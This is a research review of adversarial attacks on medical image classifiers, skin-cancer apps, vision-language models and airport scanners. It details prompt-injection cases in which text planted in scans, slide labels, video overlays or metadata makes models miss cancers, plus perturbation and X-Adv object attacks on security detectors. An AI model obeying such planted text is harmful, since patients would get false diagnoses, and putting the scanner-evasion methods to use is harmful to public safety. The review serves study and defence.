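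These results also qualify Ma and colleagues' claim that medical images are easy to attack. In the black-box setting, Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect. At 0.02, the researchers saw faint traces on chest X-rays, though hardly any on the other images. They judged this by eye, comparing altered and original images side by side, and say a blinded study with medical experts would be better.

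### One perturbation for every image

The perturbations described so far had to be calculated separately for each image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, looked for a single pattern that would mislead a model on any image. Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images one at a time. For each image, it adds a small change to the pattern that would mislead the model, while keeping the pattern's total size below a limit. The attacker needs the model only to make the pattern, and can then add the pattern to any new image without further calculation.

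The tests covered seven architectures on three tasks: classifying skin lesions into seven types, assigning one of four labels to cross-sectional scans of the retina, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The adversarial pattern's overall magnitude was 4% of an average image's for skin and chest images, and 6% for retinal scans. With Inception-v3, the adversarial pattern changed the label of 92% of skin images, 70% of retinal scans and 82% of chest X-rays. Random patterns of the same magnitude changed 14%, 1% and 2%, respectively.

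The score counts changed labels, which understates the damage in some cases. On chest X-rays, the pattern changed only about 50% of the labels from two of the seven networks. But half of those X-rays showed pneumonia and half did not, and the pattern made each of these networks give nearly all of them the same label, which left it with no diagnostic value.

Hirano and colleagues also made patterns that push classifiers towards a chosen diagnosis. One raised the share of skin images that Inception-v3 labelled as melanoma from 12% to 94%. Against VGG16, an older design, the share rose only from 8% to 40%. Architecture therefore matters more when an attack aims for a chosen diagnosis than when it aims for any error.

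These patterns were made from the target's training images, which an outsider seldom has. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, a 2022 follow-up, reports that everyday photographs can be used instead, because the medical networks were first trained to classify such photographs. This fits Bortsova and colleagues' finding about pretraining and is another reason to doubt that keeping the medical images private is enough protection.

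### Newer models and phone apps

The networks in these studies are now old, but recent tests on similar ones have had broadly the same results. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) found that three black-box methods reliably made current skin-image classifiers less accurate. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which used mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, still describes ordinary medical classifiers as highly vulnerable.

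In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) tested apps that people can download. They covered the camera lens of a phone or tablet with a transparent sticker that has faint coloured dots and looks much like an ordinary protective film. The sticker is a physical form of universal perturbation because it affects every picture the camera takes, without the attacker touching an image file.

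The researchers first simulated the stickers on eleven networks trained on the same skin images. A pattern made for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, caused errors on 79% to 92% of images in nine of the other ten networks. Random dots caused errors on 15% to 25% of images, about the networks' normal error rate. The tenth, a small vision transformer (a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches), made errors on 44%. The larger vision transformer was among the nine, so the newer design is not a dependable defence.

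Oda and Takemoto then printed the stickers and tested them on three apps without knowing which models the apps used. DermoApp, which outputs only "melanoma" or "not melanoma", missed 33 of 100 melanomas with a bare lens and 83 with the ResNet-18 sticker. Missed melanomas rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 on SkiniveMD, which is intended for health professionals, and from 3 to 12 out of 20 on Blemish Types. Errors on benign moles hardly changed, and on two of the apps they fell slightly.

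The stickers hid cancers, whereas the *Science* figure shows a false alarm. In the simulations, the patterns mostly shifted classifications towards "vascular lesion", a harmless growth of blood vessels. If they have a similar effect in DermoApp, the app would label a melanoma "not melanoma", a dangerous error, but would still correctly label a mole "not melanoma".

The optimised dots may not account for all of the large rise in missed melanomas. The tests compared the printed stickers with a bare lens, not with a printed sticker of random dots, so they do not separate the pattern's effect from that of any tinted film. The pattern made for MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, had done poorly in simulation, with error rates of 29% to 50% on other networks. Once printed, it made DermoApp miss 73% of melanomas, nearly as many as the best patterns did, which would be expected if tint or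 blur caused some of the misses.

The apps also photographed images on a monitor, and SkiniveMD classified only 57.5% of them correctly before the attack, well below the roughly 90% its developer reports. It classified only 8 of the 20 melanoma images correctly before the attack, and 7 of those 8 results flipped. The test shows that some marketed apps fail when someone tampers with the lens, but it does not reliably measure how often. This attack also does not apply to hospital software that receives images from a scanner, because there is no phone lens to tamper with.

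The main change since 2018 is the use of medical foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to many tasks. Despite their greater size and broader training, at least some of those that also read text are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of conventionally fine-tuned medical vision-language models to about 25%, although they had scored well on clean images.

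On present evidence, the old white-box results hold for conventionally trained networks, including some much larger than those of 2018. The old black-box results are less general because they come from tests in which the attacker had an unusually good copy of the target. With a poorer copy, the success rate ranges from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the type of image and on whether the copy and the target share pretraining.

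### From a success rate to a risk

A white-box accuracy of 0% means that a standard method found a harmful change for every image in the test set, which proves that these classifiers have the weakness. It is not an estimate of how often a clinic's software will be wrong, because the researchers attacked every image and had access to the model and the correct diagnosis.

How often someone could use the weakness on a deployed product depends on whether an attacker can reach the image before the software processes it, how closely the attacker's substitute model resembles the product's, and whether the perturbation survives any resizing or compression. Bortsova and colleagues noted that they knew of no published study of medical systems that explicitly defined what the attacker could know and do. They advise developers to ask first whether users where the system is deployed have a motive to manipulate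 the result and whether they could alter the input unnoticed, neither of which can be determined by testing the model in a laboratory.

Tests with accidental image damage come closer to measuring how often classifiers would fail in practice, because hospitals can count how often scans are blurred or noisy. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of degradation to images from eight imaging methods. On questions about the images, the medical models lost less than 20% of their accuracy, while Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, lost 54%. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also tests common classifiers with natural corruptions.

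Good results on such tests do not show that a classifier will withstand attacks. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the pixel changes from their attacks into random positions, which kept the amount of change the same but destroyed the pattern. The shuffled changes lowered the retinal classifier's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.85. In their original positions, the changes lowered it to 0.44 under the one-step attack and 0.56 under projected gradient descent.

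## Laboratory tests on models that read images and text together

Unlike the classifiers and phone apps in the tests so far, a vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, write the probability of an answer y, given an image I and a text x, as

π(y | I, x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | I, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each token yₜ depends on the image I, the text x and the answer so far. The formula does not separate commands from evidence, so a sentence printed in the corner of a CT slice (part of I) can steer the answer, as can the user's question (part of x).

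In many medical tests of prompt injection, the planted text is a false statement, such as the word "benign", rather than an instruction, and the model answers as if it were true. The text can also be planted outside the image. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a set of 9,697 test cases, covers text planted in the user's prompt and in medical documents that a system looks up before it answers.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

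Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients, each showing a conspicuous cancer that a tissue examination had confirmed. The set included three each of liver CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides. The researchers planted an instruction for the model to describe the organ but call it healthy. They put it in the user's prompt, in the image, or in another image sent just before. They tried bold, low-contrast and tiny lettering in the images.

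Researchers made 594 attacks that planted text in the input of four models from 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. They excluded a fifth, Gemini 1.5, because its safeguards blocked radiology images. GPT-4o failed to report the cancer in 22% of its answers without the planted text and in 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest miss rates, at 17% without the text and 57% with it.

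Using low-contrast lettering to hide the text worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but Claude 3 Opus's miss rate was only 14% with low-contrast lettering, compared with 69% with bold. Its miss rate was 35% with no attack, so the faint text probably had no effect on it.

Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment measured only how often the text could make a model miss one. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes this one as not mimicking real-world use because it intentionally misrepresents the case. That is a good reason not to treat 89% as an error rate for ordinary practice, but it is a weaker objection to a test of sabotage, because such a test has to misrepresent something.

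### False readouts in surgical video

Zhang and colleagues tested for both missed findings and false alarms. They used 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a needle left in the abdomen. The planted text was a status line in the corner that looked like the output of another detection program.

On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, was right 70% of the time, but only 3% of the time when the status line falsely reported bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, fell from 90% to 67%, and its output occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video. Across all tasks, text in only the first frame lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 44%, and text throughout the clip lowered it to 24%.

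The researchers also disguised a false "no bleeding" message as ordinary equipment information. o4-mini-high was right on half of the clips that showed bleeding, whether it saw the disguised message or the plain status line. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 93% of these clips with the disguised message and 77% with the plain one.

### One word on a mole

The newest models with published figures for planted text are Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested them in April 2026 through the companies' ordinary websites. They used 52 magnified skin images, half of melanomas and half of benign moles, and added one word in small type in a corner, always the opposite of the true diagnosis.

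The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in the three studies. In the study by Clusmann and colleagues, a wrong answer is a missed cancer, and the attacks include all their forms of planted text. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the text stayed on screen throughout the clip.

| Model | Generation | Test | No planted text | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | Clusmann and colleagues | 35% | 70% |
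| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Same | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Same | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 2024 | Same | 41% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | 26% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Same | 20% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 2025 | Same | 35% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 2025 | Same | 30% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | Güler and colleagues | 38% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Same | 41% | 100% |
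| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | Same | 42% | 98% |

The tasks and planted texts in the table differ, so it does not show that newer models are easier to mislead. In the one test that included two generations of Gemini, the newer one was harder to mislead. The skin test was also unusually favourable to the attacker. A model that simply repeated the planted word would get every answer wrong, and these models could get little information from the images to counter it. Even without an attack, they did only slightly better than a coin toss, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

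Text may mislead a model most easily when the model is unsure what the image shows. In the surgical test, the false status line misled all four models less on bleeding, which three of them had recognised perfectly, than on the average task. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since the cancers that GPT-4o reported as absent were conspicuous.

Putting the word in the image file's metadata and leaving the picture untouched worked just as well. Güler and colleagues could not see how the websites process uploaded files, so they did not establish how the word reached the models. The result applies to those websites in April 2026 and may not hold for the same models in other software.

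All three models now have successors. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) uses synthetic images to test GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, and counts false positives and false negatives in their descriptions of clinical photographs. This test differs from planting text, so the 2026 rows in the table cannot be assumed to apply to the newest models.

### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues checked slides at five German institutions for *A pen mark is all you need* and found pen marks on 18% of them. Two thirds of the marked slides, or about one in eight of all slides, had readable text.

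The researchers then added labels to 42 slides and asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to identify the stage of a tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes or the type of mutation. The models were right 84% to 100% of the time when the label was correct, and never when it was false. Misleading watermarks were nearly as effective as false labels. Accuracy fell from between 18% and 43% without a logo to between 0% and 9% when slides of ovarian cancer carried the logo of an invented prostate cancer centre, or vice versa.

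This reliance on labels usually helps, because a pathologist's note is more often right than wrong. But if the test slides still carry their original handwritten notes, a model can score well by reading them, so an ordinary accuracy test can overstate how well it interprets the images. Mayer and colleagues' anatomy test showed a similar reliance on hints in the question.

### Why a second opinion from the same image often fails

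The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore the text. In the pen-mark study, every model's accuracy on images with false labels stayed below 7% even when the prompt said to look only at the tissue. Clusmann and colleagues tried a prompt demanding ethical behaviour, which reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not protect the other three models. Using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content in the image and review the first answer did not solve the problem either.

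Repeating the question does not help detect the attack. Without an attack, the models in the skin test contradicted themselves across three attempts on 15% to 25% of images. With the planted word, they gave the same wrong answer all three times on at least 98% of images. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same or rose, so a user who judged reliability by consistency or confidence would trust the manipulated answers more.

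Step-by-step reasoning had mixed results in the surgical test. It raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on attacked bleeding clips from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The models got the flow and amount of blood wrong as well as the verdict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts perception before the model reaches a decision. The models may instead have written descriptions to fit the conclusion the text suggested. The written steps alone can't show which explanation is right.

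Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, calculated how many errors can be caught by comparing the answers of two components. Each component in their system judges whether a photographed skin lesion is cancer. One cuts the lesion out of the photo, finds the five most similar pictures in a labelled library and takes the majority label. The other is a small open vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-Med-7B), which also sees the results of the library search. Faint text over the lesion misled both components in 55% of all cases. Because there are only two possible answers, two wrong components always agree, so an alarm triggered by disagreement doesn't go off. Such an alarm could catch at most 29% of the cases in which at least one component was wrong.

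Changing the order of processing nearly doubled that share. When the system searched the library with the whole photograph instead of the cut-out lesion, shrinking the photograph made the text too small for the search to read. Both components were then wrong in 35% of cases, and the alarm could catch 57% of errors. The two versions of the system were almost equally accurate on unaltered photographs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

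Software that detects only lettering did better, catching 83% of the altered photographs at a setting meant to flag 5% of clean ones. In pathology, though, it would also flag every slide with a legitimate note, and removing the notes would discard useful information. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a defence for systems in which several models discuss a medical question. When the added note was true, the defence lowered accuracy from 95% to 88% in one system and from 96% to 91% in another.

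Extra training is another option. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained a version of their open medical model on about 17,000 misleading examples, all built from one kind of image to test whether any resistance to attack would carry over to other kinds. They describe their models as more robust to attack, but conclude that current vision-language models remain vulnerable to misleading captions and labels.

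### MedFocusLeak: changing only the background

A text detector would not stop MedFocusLeak, an attack that Ghosh and colleagues published in April 2026, because the altered image contains no readable words. Like the attacks tested on classifiers, it uses a perturbation, but it changes the background and leaves the diagnostically important region untouched. The perturbation makes substitute models process the background as if it resembled a written false diagnosis. It also shifts their attention, the weight they give each part of the image, from the lesion to the background. The attacker then sends the altered image to a different model and relies on the effect to transfer. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

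The researchers used 1,000 X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images, mammograms and skin images. An older GPT model scored the attack by comparing each model's report on the altered image with its report on the original. A higher score means a more misleading but still plausible change, and the maximum is apparently 1. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL-8B and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both small open models, and 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical one. Scores were lower on the large commercial models of 2025, ranging from 0.45 to 0.51 on GPT-5 and from 0.43 to 0.52 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the type of image. Without the shift in attention, the score on Gemini fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

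These scores are not success rates, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the diagnoses changed. A report could also score well by moving away from a diagnosis that was already wrong. A separate test on 100 chest X-rays counted wrong classifications, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on BioMedLlama-Vision.

The evidence that the attack is hard to see is weaker than the paper suggests. Its automatic measure of stealth is the similarity between the original and altered images as judged by a medical image-text model, which averaged 0.85 but is weak evidence of what a radiologist would notice. Three medical interns also rated image quality, giving an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant noticeable changes in a readable image and 5 meant no visible difference. The attack could change a pixel by up to 16 grey levels, about three times the limit in the 2018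 experiment on classifiers. With a limit of 4 levels, the score on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

Simple clean-up of the image also helped more than the paper's emphasis on robustness suggests. Adding noise or applying a standard filtering method lowered the attack's score to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. The attack is more limited on tissue slides because they often have little background.

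Other researchers have also transferred perturbations to commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes diagnostic errors by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in a case study with 100 chest X-rays.

### How this compares with attacks on classifiers

Planting text takes far less skill than calculating a perturbation. The attacker needs no substitute model or gradients, and the same word misled models from three companies. The attacker must still alter the image or the question before it reaches the model, which may be easier when a doctor sends it to an outside company than when it stays on the hospital's network. Making every answer wrong, as in the skin test, also requires knowing the correct diagnosis for every image, but someone who only wants to hide a particular cancer can write "benign" without that knowledge.

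A clinician is more likely to notice planted text than a faint perturbation if they look at the image the model received. But a word in a corner can pass for a routine label, and text planted in metadata does not appear in the picture. The model's answer may not reveal the attack either. In the skin test, the planted word reversed the diagnosis but left most other details, such as the patient's estimated age and the site of the lesion, about as accurate as before.

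The general-purpose models in these tests were not approved for diagnosis. *A pen mark is all you need* noted in December 2024 that no vision-language model was licensed as a medical device. Güler and colleagues describe the 2026 models they tested as consumer products, not certified tools for clinical decisions. But patients and non-specialists already send photographs of moles to chatbots, and a dermatologist may never see those images.

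## Laboratory and physical tests on baggage scanners

The best-known physical object built to fool image recognition is a 3D-printed toy turtle from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Its colour pattern made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle. Press coverage soon connected the turtle with airport security, although the experiment used only an ordinary camera.

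### The turtle and the camera

Earlier perturbations often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by optimising an average over many simulated photographs, much as Brown and colleagues did for their printed patch. In slightly simplified form, the attacker looks for the colour pattern x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

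Here x is the turtle's original pattern, and t turns a pattern into a picture of the turtle with random angle, distance and lighting. P(y | …) is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label y. The function d measures how different the two pictures would look to a person, λ sets how much that difference counts, and E is the average over the random views. Each pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the turtle's surface, so a computer can work backwards from the classifier's output to each patch of colour and adjust it.

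The researchers then took 100 photographs of the printed turtle. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of them, gave another wrong label in 16%, and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2%. For a baseball printed in the same way, the label was "espresso" in 59% of photographs and "baseball" in 10%. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

The researchers picked the label "rifle" at random, and their white-box attack targeted Inception-v3, a public classifier for everyday photographs. But a harmless toy classified as a gun obviously suggested a use against security screening, and Fortune (2017) named airport scanners among the systems that might be vulnerable. MIT CSAIL, at the researchers' university, made the same connection in its announcement, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, which asked readers to imagine a bomb altered slightly so that a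 security scanner would miss it. The announcement called this scenario years away, said there was no evidence of anyone using such manipulation, and named X-ray imaging as one reason disguising a bomb would be extremely difficult.

That last reservation matters most, because the turtle attack consists entirely of surface colour. Suppose a coat of paint is 0.1 millimetres thick and has an attenuation coefficient of 0.5 per centimetre. It lets through exp(−0.005), or 99.5% of the beam, which changes the image by about one grey level out of 255. Another colour of paint would let through nearly the same amount. In the formula, t(x′) hardly changes when x′ changes, so the gradient is close to zero and the attacker has almost nothing to optimise. The turtle also caused a false alarm, whereas a smuggler wants a missed weapon, but this is a smaller obstacle because the method works for any label.

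### Designing for a scanner

In X-Adv, Liu and colleagues kept the general method but changed what the attacker controls. An X-ray scan records an object's shape, so they added an object to the bag and optimised its shape. They replaced the simulated camera with a simulated scanner, a formula that predicts how an object of a given thickness and material will appear in a scan. They fitted the formula to scans of known samples. The computer could then work backwards from a detector's output, through the simulated scan, to the object's shape.

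The object's position also affects the result but has no usable gradient, so a separate program learned by trial and error which positions worked without covering the prohibited item. Liu and colleagues expected an attacker to rely on transfer, because checkpoint staff would not let anyone submit one bag after another.

The researchers first tested the attack digitally by pasting simulated objects into scans from OPIXray, a public set of 8,885 artificially composed bag images that show five kinds of knives and scissors. They attacked two general-purpose detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and two made for bag scans, DOAM and LIM. The table gives the mAP. As a control, the researchers added objects whose shape and position they had not optimised.

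| Detector | Unaltered scans | Control object | Object designed on this detector | Object designed on another detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72 | 61 | 19 | 27–46 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65 | 53 | 23 | 28–30 |
| DOAM | 74 | 68 | 23 | 39–55 |
| LIM | 73 | 66 | 22 | 39–54 |

The control objects lowered the detectors' performance by 6 to 12 points, so extra clutter does some harm by itself, but the optimisation caused most of the drop. The loss varied across items. Under attack, DOAM's average precision was still 65 for one kind of item but only 4 for another.

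Objects designed against one detector also worked against the others, though usually less well. The test favoured the attacker because all four detectors contained the same standard network, VGG-16, and started from weights trained on the same everyday photographs. Similarities like these made attacks transfer better between medical classifiers, so attacks would probably transfer less well to a manufacturer's own detector.

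Liu and colleagues' four detectors were also weak by later standards. *Seeing Through the Data*, by Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues, reports an mAP of 85 to 92 for six newer designs on unaltered OPIXray scans. The gap was widest for straight knives, on which the newer designs scored 76 to 84 and Liu's detectors 36 to 41. The medical classifiers in the 2018 experiment showed that higher accuracy does not imply resistance to attack. The newer designs might therefore lose just as much accuracy under attack, but the X-Adv figures cannot show whether they would.

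On HiXray, a larger set of scans from airport machines, the attack lowered the detectors' mAP by 24 to 32 points, from between 63 and 67 before the attack. Most of the eight kinds of item in this set are everyday belongings such as phones, water and chargers. Laptops were almost unaffected, with an average precision of at least 94 on every detector under attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the image that a small added object cannot outweigh it. This fits Isaac-Medina and colleagues' finding that the items detectors missed on unaltered scans were typically smaller than average. Another kind of item had an average precision of about 0 before any attack and could not fall further, so the drop in mAP slightly understates the damage to the rest.

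### Why a fall in mAP is not the share of weapons missed

The mAP falls when a detector raises false alarms as well as when it misses knives, so it can drop a long way without a single missed knife. A fall from 74 to 23 therefore does not show that the detector went from finding three knives in four to finding one in four.

Suppose the test bags contain two knives, and before an attack a detector marks both and nothing else. Its average precision is 100. An attack then adds three false boxes, each with a higher confidence score than either knife. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, 1 of the first 4 is right at the first knife, and 2 of 5 are right at the second. The average precision is the mean of 0.25 and 0.4, or about 33 out of 100. If a different attack hides one knife completely and adds no false boxes, the average precision is 50. The first attack is therefore more damaging as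 measured by mAP, even though the detector still finds both knives.

The standard version of X-Adv tries to make the detector give any wrong label. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that pushes everything towards "background", which means nothing of interest. Against DOAM on OPIXray, the standard version reduced the mAP to 23 and the background version only to 39. But the background version caused DOAM to miss more items, counting as a miss any item it failed to mark with a confidence of at least 0.8. DOAM missed 1,632 of the test set's roughly 1,780 items (about 92%) under the background version and 1,274 (about 72%) under the standard version. Not all of these misses are due to the attack, because 0.8 is a strict threshold and DOAM would miss some items in unaltered scans too.

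The standard version had the lower mAP because it produced more false boxes with high confidence. At a checkpoint where an operator looks at every bag that triggers an alarm, those boxes would hurt the smuggler, because even a false box beside a hidden knife would lead the operator to look at the bag. A wrong label may not help the smuggler either. If the detector labels a folding knife as a utility knife, the mAP calculation counts a missed folding knife and a false utility knife, but the bag still triggers a knife alarm.

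Security depends on how often a bag containing a weapon fails to raise any alarm at the threshold the checkpoint uses. Neither the mAP nor the count of missed items measures this. The background version is probably closer to what a smuggler would want, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but most of their results, including the main figures from the physical test, are for the standard version.

### The test with real bags

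For the physical test, Liu and colleagues used a copy of DOAM to design objects, had them printed, and packed them with prohibited blades among belongings borrowed from staff and students. Workers then put the luggage through a commercial scanner of a kind common at stations and airports, but a different model from the one the researchers had used to fit their simulation. The researchers then tested three detectors on the resulting 80 attacked scans.

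The tests compared three positions for the object: the one the search program had found most effective, one slightly away from it, and a random one anywhere in the bag. The table gives the mAP for each.

| Detector | No added object | Best placement | Slightly moved | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91 | 33 | 51 | 76 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 25 | 57 | 76 |
| LIM | 96 | 29 | 51 | 77 |

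The attack therefore still works with printed objects and real X-rays. At the most effective placement, two of the three detectors did about as badly as in a digital simulation of the same attack, or slightly worse. Performance fell more for Faster R-CNN and LIM than for DOAM, although the researchers had designed the objects using DOAM. Objects designed around other kinds of prohibited item also worked, lowering the mAP to 46.

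Placement made a large difference, however. The detectors regained 18 to 33 points after a slight shift, and random placement left each within 15 to 20 points of its normal score. Luggage gets tilted and turned on its way to the scanner, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a passenger cannot control the angle at which it is scanned. The best-placement figures show what is physically possible, but the results an attacker could rely on are closer to those in the other two columns.

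Even at random placement, the design may not account for the whole loss. The physical comparison has no control object like the one used in the digital tests, where ordinary clutter alone caused a loss of up to 12 points. Clutter could therefore explain most of the 15 to 20 point loss at random placement, but not most of the much larger loss at the best placement.

The sample is also small. The 80 scans cover four kinds of blade, or about 20 scans each if evenly spread, so a few detections either way would noticeably change the average precision for one kind. The detectors were also trained on scans from the same model of scanner with the same four kinds of blade, whereas real checkpoints handle a far wider range of luggage. The match between training and test scans probably explains why the detectors scored above 90 before the attack, when similar detectors scored 65 to 74 on OPIXray.

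The researchers write in the paper's introduction that they successfully attacked "a commercial X-ray security inspection system", which overstates their result. The scanner was commercial, but they had no access to the manufacturer's detection software, which was a trade secret. They instead used detectors they had trained themselves, including a Faster R-CNN that they describe as similar to the manufacturer's. The test shows that a real scanner faithfully records the adversarial shape, but not how the manufacturer's software would respond to the image. It also doesn't show how products that have passed official tests would respond, because none were included.

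Liu and colleagues are more cautious in their ethics statement, where they write that an attacker would still find it difficult to get a prohibited item through because human inspectors also check the luggage. This is their judgement, since no screeners took part in the experiment, and it is less convincing where nobody opens an image unless the software raises an alarm.

### Defences and disclosure

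Liu and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest, data augmentation, adds patches that look like foreign objects to some training scans so that the detector learns to ignore them. On OPIXray, this raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23 to 47 and left its mAP on unaltered scans at 74. The patches were not optimised, so a developer can add them with almost no extra computation.

Adversarial training, which uses attacked scans as training examples, did somewhat better. An SSD detector trained on X-Adv objects scored 53 under attack, compared with 19 for the undefended version, and again lost nothing on unaltered scans. The test objects were different from those in training. Training on pixel perturbations made with projected gradient descent instead gave the detector almost no protection against X-Adv. On one kind of knife, its average precision under attack was 20, compared with 24 for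 the undefended detector. Resistance to faint changes across a whole image evidently doesn't carry over to a solid object in one part of it.

Both defences improved detection in physical scans. At the best placement, data augmentation raised DOAM's mAP from 33 to 51, and a detector with adversarial training reached 59. That detector scored 91 without the attack, so it was still badly weakened. Under attack, its average precision on one of the four kinds of blade was only 18. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers redesigned the objects to beat each defended detector. An attacker who knew about the defence would do so, which could lower the scores.

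The remaining defence was a separate classifier meant to recognise attacked scans. The researchers trained it on objects made by an older method and tested it on X-Adv objects. Its accuracy was 57% to 63% on OPIXray and 75% to 77% on HiXray, and the researchers concluded that it had failed to generalise to a new attack.

The reported figures allow a more hopeful interpretation. The same classifier had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, which is compatible with accuracy as low as 57% only if the threshold was badly set. The new attack probably produced scores above those of clean scans but below the threshold. A developer who had not seen the new attack could still set a threshold from clean scans alone, for example one that flags 5% of them. With an AUC this high, that threshold would probably catch most of the attacked scans. It is unclear whether an airport could tolerate so many extra false alarms,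 or whether the threshold would still work against an attacker who designs the object to deceive both the detector and the classifier.

To help others test their detectors, Liu and colleagues published XAD, a dataset with 4,537 ordinary scans for training and 1,050 for testing. The test scans show 210 arrangements of items, each scanned once without an attack and once at each of four levels of severity. DOAM's mAP fell from 92 on the unattacked scans to 28 at the highest level. The researchers also disclosed their results and defences to two X-ray inspection companies and to a user of such systems at an airport checkpoint. They say they helped these organisations take a first step towards adversarial training. Some of the industry has therefore known about the problem since 2023 at the latest, but the paper gives no results for the retrained software, so it does not show whether anyone has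 fixed the problem.

### CT scanners

X-Adv applies to scanners that produce flat, single-view images. In a CT scanner's three-dimensional image, an added object and a knife appear in separate places, even if they would overlap or nearly touch in a flat scan. The X-Adv figures therefore may not apply to CT.

The software may also look for something other than shape. According to *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019), established CT systems compare what they find with predefined signatures of threat materials. An object with an optimised outline does not change the density of an explosive elsewhere in the bag, so there is reason to expect some resistance to the attack, at least for explosives. There is less reason to expect it for knives and guns, which a detector has to recognise largely by shape. A CT detector that has learned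 those shapes from examples is a deep network like the others, and only an adversarial test on CT data could show how much the third dimension helps.

### Body scanners

Many airport body scanners use millimetre waves, short radio waves that pass through clothing. The scanner sends out a signal from many positions, records the echoes, and calculates an image from them. In earlier security research, Mowery and colleagues attacked a full-body X-ray scanner in 2014, but Liu and colleagues point out that the attack did not target a neural network.

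Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, studied what happens when an attacker transmits a signal of their own into the receiver. They describe the measurements as

y = Hα + a + v

where α is how strongly each point of the scene reflects, H describes how the waves travel, a is the attacker's signal and v is noise. The scanner's software knows nothing of a and calculates the image from y as usual. The attacker uses gradients to choose a so that the resulting picture is blank or shows a different object.

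This resembles content tampering more than it resembles X-Adv, because the operator and the software get the same false picture, but the attacker doesn't need access to any file.

The researchers tested ten algorithms that turn echoes into images, five classical and five based on deep learning. They compared the images using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. In attacks meant to replace an object with a blank image, the classical algorithms' images had an average similarity of 0.13 to the true image and 0.85 to the blank one. For the deep-learning algorithms, the figures were 0.18 and 0.57, and the attack needed about 20 times as much power on average as it did against the classical ones. When the attacker was limited to a tenth of the scanner's power, all five deep-learning algorithms produced images closer to the true object than to a blank, but the attack still mostly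 hid the object in images from four of the five classical algorithms.

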